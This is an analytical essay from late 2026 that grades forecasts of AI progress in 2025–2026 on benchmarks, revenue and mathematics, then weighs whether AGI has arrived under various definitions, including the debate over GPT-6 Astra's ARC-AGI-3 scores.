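Epoch AI worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to score 421 people's forecasts for 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), they answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. During those weeks, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Some respondents therefore knew much more than others.

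| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
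| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good for test scores but poor for revenue. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion for revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure would have produced only about $19.2 billion.

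People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could be due to chance. This is not so surprising, because someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades. Ege Erdil, for example, doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI very well, so high scores needn't change his date. The comparison also leaves out most people with very long timelines, since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

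### Forecasts for 2026

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts on both tests were higher than most of the panel's.

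Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores too literally. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

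The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon went out of date even faster. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

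Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made a similar mistake in January 2026. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued. She put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by 5 March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

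That revision may have gone too far. METR's November figure of roughly 40 hours is well above her January median and well below her March one. The tasks had changed by then, and stronger models have come out since, so neither forecast has a final score yet.

Revenue beat the forecasts again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be too high.

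Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 Todd judged that there had been none. But this doesn't help to choose between people who expect AI to transform the economy in 2032 and people who think it never will, since both would have made the same forecast.

### The failed mathematics forecasts

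Forecasters did worst on mathematics. The 2023 survey of AI researchers estimated that AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. By late November, the list of results in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also included the Riemann hypothesis.

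Forecasters who gave probabilities did only a little better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, although that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

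The panel's forecasts look a lot like the historical base rate. Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the prize began, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would have been 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. So for the first few years, the median expert expected AI to do about as well as mathematicians had done without it.

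Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities cited this record. Some also pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication, so they were partly forecasting how quickly the committee would act. But others said that current AI couldn't do such creative work at all, or that it would need an entirely new design, and they were wrong about that regardless of what the committee decides.

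Expertise in mathematics did little to help people forecast AI's progress in the field. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses after OpenAI announced solutions to many open problems on 6 October. Tim Santens described one result as something "I thought was complete science fiction". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted progress like this. When he did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

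People can avoid learning from a missed forecast like this by deciding afterwards that the milestone never mattered. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have seen AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to panic. He complains that people now say they always expected it and name some new feat that would change their minds. Some of them may have a real argument that mathematics is a special case, but it would be more convincing if they had made it before September.

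### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* contains many numbers, partly so that its writers could check it later. Lifland and Kokotajlo give each prediction a pace, where 1 means that the world is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall pace for 2025, roughly 65%, is an average across categories. The plain average of the individual predictions (75%) and their median (84%) are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

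The scenario's worst early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. The new estimate leaves out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. But the scenario has been too slow in places. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

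Its political predictions have been less accurate. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China is merging its AI projects under state direction, and the leading American company is secure against major criminal hackers. China apparently hasn't begun such a merger, and the project doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic is that secure. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the forecasters for 2025 also did. Forecasters may make this mistake because they think about AI much more than most people do.

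### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18. By September 2026, however, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The three predictions by company leaders all missed. These findings are compatible because the ledger counts a late success as a failure, while Todd estimates the delay.

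Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was wrong about the date but right about the direction, at a time when many people thought the idea was absurd. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code at Anthropic, which must be one of the companies that use AI most. The prediction was still wrong for programmers in general.

Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. That October, Andrej Karpathy was still calling agents "slop". Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he and thousands of other programmers decided that agents could do serious work. Wiblin notes that developers had made no visible progress on continual learning or the other things agents supposedly needed first.

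Demis Hassabis came closest. He said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". An AI from OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it after about 20 months.

Optimists have also overestimated AI revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, a scorecard from before April 2026, called this his clearest miss, since the best figure at the time was $60 billion. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

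Forecasts about jobs take longer to come true, or may be wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The ledger grades his claim by that number, which makes it clearly wrong about employment, but the number of radiologists doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

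A simple count of hits can also mislead because it ignores how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That is a far better rate than the ledger's one in five, but the ledger tracks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are usually extreme.

### How far should an AGI date move?

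Nearly all these scores come from a few years and a few kinds of question, so counting the misses overstates the evidence. For each of the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, the experts had given the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But better methods for training models to reason probably contributed to several of the results. If a single cause explains all four, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

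The questions also had to be easy to settle, which favours the checkable work that AI is best at. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench's research problems are much tidier than real research.

Several of the scorers graded their own work. Todd graded his own forecasts, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Eli Lifland helped run the 2025 survey and gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. They chose which predictions to count and how to average them, and with *AI 2027* that choice moved the result from about 60% to 84%. They published their misses and methods, so there is no reason to suspect cheating.

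Even a perfect record on short-run questions might not make someone's long-run forecasts more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. We therefore couldn't use their accuracy to tell which view was right, and we probably can't use short-run accuracy to tell which AGI date is right either.

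Forecasters who misjudged the pace of progress should still change their AGI dates. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone had a median of 2045, and that in the next 18 months AI made the progress they had expected to take 30 months. They now have 17.5 years' worth of expected progress left. If they think the speedup was temporary, their median moves to 2044. If they think the faster pace will continue, the remaining progress takes 10.5 years and their median moves to 2037.

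Most people who were surprised by 2025 and 2026 should probably choose an answer between those two, since their errors were mostly in the same direction for several years. Someone who expected the high test scores, and whose late date depends on robots or on work that a computer can't mark, has much less reason to change it. Someone whose late date depended on AI being unable to do original mathematics should make it much earlier.

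The company leaders' record doesn't justify taking their AGI dates at face value. In spring 2025 they predicted AGI within five years. Multiplying that by Todd's factor of one to three gives a date between 2030 and 2040, but nobody knows whether a factor that worked for six-month predictions works for five-year ones.

The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and AI experts put it at 9%.

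## Has AGI already arrived?

Several prominent people already say that AGI exists. Some are academics who have argued for the claim, and others are heads of companies with a commercial interest in it. They are right if AGI only has to be broad, but wrong under most of the definitions that forecasters use. The claim is hardest to judge for Competent AGI, the level at which a system matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks.

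### General but unreliable

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, formerly its director of research, argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the new language models were broad enough to count as AGI. Unlike earlier AI, they wrote, these models could handle tasks that nobody had trained them for. They expected people to look back on the models as the first true AGI, just as we now regard ENIAC, a machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was feeble by later standards.

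Agüera y Arcas has since explained why learning to predict words would produce such breadth. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, Musser reports, because predicting the next word well takes extensive knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it to brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clear separation in language models, so once a model has language, people can ask it to attempt almost anything.

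In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis accused people who say AGI has arrived of lowering the standard for it. The models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing facts. Marcus and Davis also argued that finding new uses for a technology doesn't make it intelligent. Graphics chips were built for video games and are now used to train AI, but nobody calls them AGI.

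The comparison with graphics chips is weak, because a programmer has to adapt a chip to each new use, while a language model needs only a request. The complaint that the models kept getting things wrong is much stronger, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not include it among their four reasons for people's reluctance to accept AGI: doubts about the tests, attachment to rival theories of AI, belief in human exceptionalism and fear of the economic consequences. The writer Stephen Downes, who was sympathetic to the essay, thought only the first of these was a good objection.

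The two sides agreed on many of the facts about language models in 2023, including that they could attempt a huge range of tasks. They disagreed about how well a system has to do those tasks to count as AGI. Morris and colleagues classify such models as "Emerging" AGI on their grid.

### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an article in *Nature*, make a stronger claim. They think language models already have general intelligence at a level comparable to ours. Their argument has roughly six steps:

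1. People have general intelligence. (They assume this.)
2. It comes in degrees and in different mixtures. Children, average adults and Einstein all have it, so it can't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they talk, act and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads, and no single test settles the matter.
4. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
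5. The best language models now supply at least as much of this evidence as individual people do.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

The researchers support the fifth step by sorting the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for their university. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, and in one Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal scores at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the researchers don't require because very few people achieve it. They judged in February that models had reached the lower two tiers, and AI's mathematical results since then arguably belong in the third.

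The fourth step is more doubtful. The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked it in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Maudlin says that when we decide someone is intelligent, we infer the best explanation of their behaviour, and that this inference has to use everything we know. We know that other people have human brains, and that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, unless you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

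Maudlin adds that an enormous look-up table, with a good answer stored for every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good reason to deny that behaviour proves intelligence, but it is a weaker argument against intelligence in language models, which are far too small to store all those answers. Maudlin replies that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good answers can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

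Most forecasters can ignore this dispute because they define AGI by what a system can do. But Maudlin's point about background knowledge still matters in practice. If a person passes a law exam, we can guess fairly well how they will handle a client, because we know what people who pass them are usually like. We can't make the same guess about an AI, so passing the exam is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

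### Testing the replies to objections

One of the ten objections Chen and colleagues answer is that language models lack agency, because they don't set their own goals and usually act only when given a task. Chen and colleagues accept the description but say that "intelligence does not require autonomy", since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that *general* intelligence might still require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly.

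Models can now do some of what Conner asks. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, the player has to work out the aim, and GPT-6 Astra usually can. But somebody still has to start it playing. Whether that rules out AGI depends on the definition, and OpenAI's charter does require "highly autonomous" systems.

A second objection is that the models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan points out that this reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to write sensible answers in Chinese without understanding them.

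Searle's argument is about understanding, so it doesn't show that the predictions would be wrong. There is also now better evidence than a model's answers to questions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes how Astra kept notes on each game's objects and rules in a compact notation it had devised. When it could also write code, it built small programs to simulate one game's guards and patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened. This is hard to explain unless Astra had a model of the game, though a game with fixed rules is far simpler than the real world.

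Chen and colleagues' reply to the objection that AI makes up answers is the weakest of those considered here. They say that people also have false memories and biases, often state them confidently, and are still intelligent. This shows that making mistakes doesn't disqualify a system. But a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, as one commenter noted, and knowing the limits of your knowledge is itself a cognitive ability.

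*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to answer confidently. Newer models may do better. If they don't, they fall short of people at recognizing when the evidence is too weak for a confident answer, which matters in almost every job.

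Critics also say that models learn inefficiently, since a child needs far fewer examples. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That's true of chess, where the skill stays useful once you have it. But an employee must keep learning things that nobody taught them in advance, so a slow learner does the job worse.

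A deeper problem with the argument is that its premises are about "general intelligence" but its conclusion is about "AGI". *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, criticizes the *Nature* piece for this shift.

 

The slip matters because children count as generally intelligent in the second step, but hardly anyone would call a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities AGI. Most definitions of AGI compare machines with skilled adults. The argument may therefore show that language models have some kind of general intelligence without showing that they are AGI in the forecasters' sense.

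Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They argue that its pioneers meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good test scores are weak evidence of this because companies can train their models for the tests. This is a fair warning, but some of the supporting evidence is poor. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also discount AI's proofs of some lesser-known open problems as fast recombination of existing techniques. Even if that is right about those problems, it is much harder to defend for Navier–Stokes.

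### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. At a press briefing, he said AGI's creation "might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

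Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had said much the same in March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he had then pointed to the popularity of AI agents and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is a contradiction because AGI is general by definition.

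Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman's company sells Astra. In his post, Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus asked about Huang's financial incentive. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The incentive doesn't make the claim false. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because nobody can check the claim without one.

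*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, suggested that some models had reached a kind of AGI and said that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. Anthropic could test the comparison with its engineers, but it covers only programming.

### One model, two scores

The most striking evidence for Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3. Each game in this benchmark is an unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle in which the player must explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but not long before Astra's result, models could solve almost none. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

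ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard one, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
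| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two most-quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. In the standard harness, Astra does much better at the highest settings than at the lowest, but the setting hardly matters when it keeps its reasoning. That suggests Astra can work out the games but loses track of its reasoning when it has to rely on its own notes.

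The same thing had happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled the model's score.

The higher score seems the fairer comparison with the people who took the test, since they remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead treats the lower score as the model's own. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other, because it is the same for all of them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to take good enough notes to solve the games in the standard harness.

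To decide whether anybody has built an AGI, it makes sense to judge the model and harness together, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, but the harness has to be general too. If engineers must write a new harness for every kind of work, some of the generality comes from them. The Provider Adapter passes this test because preserving a model's reasoning would help with almost any long task. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the detailed instructions OpenAI had written for earlier models now make Astra perform worse, which suggests that newer models need less of this custom help.

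Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels in the harness that preserves reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. Even so, it says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

### Other tests and other critics

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, found that no test is generally accepted. Some tests require a body, including Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Others have never been tried on Astra. For the Turing test, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

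The society also warns against combining the abilities of different systems as if they belonged to one. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. It would be wrong to credit Astra with the discovery, just as it would be to treat a university as one person who knows everything its staff know.

The comparison includes a test of ten very different tasks that Marcus devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That seems right about the hardest ones, such as making Nobel-calibre discoveries, since a machine could fail at those and still match nearly every person alive. But a machine could fail any two tasks and still pass, so the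 test as a whole isn't quite as hard as its hardest tasks.

Other critics set standards that are just as debatable. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, have read far less, and still learn and reason better, a standard few people could meet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself. If it could do everything he can do, and faster, it would easily be AGI. His better objection is that it lacks a creative spark.

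Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales makes the most testable prediction. He told Information Age he is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, given how uneven AI's abilities are. One such failure would show that Astra can't do every cognitive task, but it would be little evidence that it can't do most of them.

### Which definitions are met?

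One quick way to tell if a disagreement is about facts or about the word "AGI" is to ask whether the two sides expect different results on a particular task. Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know that language models are trained on a huge amount of text, but they differ over whether a system trained that way can count as a general intelligence, so their disagreement is about the word. Whether a model can learn a job over several months, or tell when it is likely to be wrong, is a factual question that an employer could investigate without mentioning AGI.

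The verdicts below are for the best systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone, from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | Models can attempt almost any task that people can put into words |
| General intelligence, from Chen and colleagues | Yes, if behaviour is enough | Models do expert-level work in several fields |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Unclear | Models are strong at most checkable desk work but poor at lasting learning |
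| The ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory remains a weakness |
| ARC Prize's definition: learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | No | ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow kind of learning |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Models still need people to direct and check much of their work |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's definition | No | Leading models fall short of ordinary employees on some office work |
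| HLMI and full automation of labour | No | Both include physical work |

It is unclear whether AI has reached Competent AGI, partly because the evidence has changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded that AI had not met any leading definition of AGI. He said models were worse than almost any adult at several things, including managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with scammers and learning from more than about a week of experience. They also couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten one, according to OpenAI. Models can now finish some week-long software tasks, and they are much better at using a computer.

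AI is still seriously weak at learning from long experience. People can reasonably disagree about whether Competent AGI has arrived, depending on whether they count such learning as one task among hundreds or think most jobs depend on it. Morris and colleagues explicitly mention learning new skills, which gives the second view some support.

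## Will AI be far beyond humans before it counts as AGI?

AI might be far beyond humans before it counts as AGI, for three separate reasons. Its abilities are uneven, so one weakness could keep it from meeting a strict definition of AGI while it far surpasses people at everything else. Many specialised AI programs could together outdo people before anyone builds a single general one. Or AI could improve so fast around human level that AGI and superintelligence arrive almost together.

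### The weakest ability sets the date

Suppose AGI required only human-level coding and judgement, and that we could measure both as multiples of human level. An AI codes at human level today, and its coding ability doubles every six months. Its judgement is a quarter of human level and doubles every 12 months. Judgement has to double twice, so the AI becomes an AGI after 24 months. By then its coding ability has doubled four times, to 16 times human level.

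More generally, suppose the weak ability starts at a fraction w of human level and doubles every d months, while the strong one starts at human level and doubles every s months. Then:

wait for AGI = d × log₂(1/w)

level of the strong ability on that day = (1/w)^(d/s)

The table keeps coding's doubling time at six months and varies the rest.

| Judgement today | Judgement doubles every | Wait for AGI | Coding on that day |
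|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of human level | 6 months | 1 year | 4 times human level |
| 1/4 | 12 months | 2 years | 16 times |
| 1/4 | 24 months | 4 years | 256 times |
| 1/16 | 12 months | 4 years | 256 times |

The number of abilities that AGI requires also matters. Suppose a definition lists ten, and each has an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the chances are independent, there is an 11% chance that all ten reach it and a 97% chance that at least six do. If all ten depend on the same few advances, both chances are 80%. The argument from the weakest ability is therefore strong only against definitions that require every ability, rather than most of them.

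A strict definition may also require more than any person can do. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, highlights the point, from the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, that if AGI must do almost all the tasks a human can do, and "human" means a composite of many experts, then no individual qualifies either. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which is of this kind, an AI would have to beat very good professionals in every desk occupation, so it would be far more capable than any single professional on the day it first met the definition.

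### How uneven is AI?

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the ability profiles below in *A Definition of AGI*. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and full marks mean matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
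| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving them accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets great strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 would get zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, because it scores zero in at least one area. Reynolds (2025) similarly asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can hide such gaps and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

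The profile also doesn't show how far ahead of humans AI is in its best subjects, because the scores are capped at human level. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics, and a model that proves famous conjectures would also get 10.

Newer results show the same unevenness at a higher level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The two scores aren't on the same scale, and OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so they don't show that Astra is below human level at office work. Epoch AI's finding that no model met the standard expected of its employees is better evidence of that. OpenAI's models are also improving on AutomationBench, where the previous one scored only 18.1%.

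Astra also often gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured a hallucination rate of 51% at the model's highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. This rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch these errors.

The clearest evidence that AI is beyond humans at something comes from the mathematics of 2026, including AI's solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best theorem had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. The second result improved part of a bound on unusually large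 gaps that nobody had improved in more than 80 years.

The best AI is now better than every individual mathematician at proving stated conjectures. Solving one famous problem wouldn't make an AI superhuman, since great mathematicians do that too, but no person has solved this many, in such different fields, within a few months. It is much less clear that AI is better at choosing which conjectures are worth stating.

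AI's abilities have long been uneven. The AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. Companies are probably making the unevenness worse on purpose. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an industry once known for seeking general intelligence now concentrates on coding and AI research.

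### What could keep strong abilities from running ahead

The example treats coding and judgement as separate, but most work needs both. If the quality of a software project depends only on the weaker ability, the AI works at a quarter of human level today and reaches human level after 24 months, so it is never ahead of people at software projects before it becomes an AGI. If quality depends on the geometric mean of the two abilities, the AI works at half of human level today and at four times human level after 24 months.

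Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI's abilities to depend a good deal on one another. They compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and point out that advanced mathematics takes reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. Later evidence is mixed. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, excellent engineering didn't make up for poor judgement. Yet AI solved Navier–Stokes while still being poor at many other things. Somebody else had already stated that problem precisely, so the AI needed much less judgement to solve it. Strong abilities seem able to get far ahead of weak ones on precisely stated problems, but much less far ahead on projects where the AI has to decide what to do.

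Dependence between abilities can also help the weaker one improve. If superhuman coding speeds up AI research that improves judgement, judgement might double every six months instead of every 12. The AI would then become an AGI after one year, with coding at only four times human level.

Some abilities have ceilings. An AI can add up a restaurant bill faster than a person, but it can't be 16 times as accurate. Tests have ceilings too. Astra can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, however much better it gets at mathematics.

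The example also relies on "sixteen times human level", which isn't an established unit. At coding, it could mean working 16 times as fast, finishing tasks 16 times as long, or making a sixteenth as many mistakes. Sixteen copies of an ordinary programmer can do 16 times as much work without being any more skilled. METR's time horizon is a real unit for some software work, but nobody has an equivalent for judgement. We can't forecast how large AI's lead will be when it becomes AGI, but we can say with some confidence that when it first matches people at its worst task, it will already be well ahead of them at many others.

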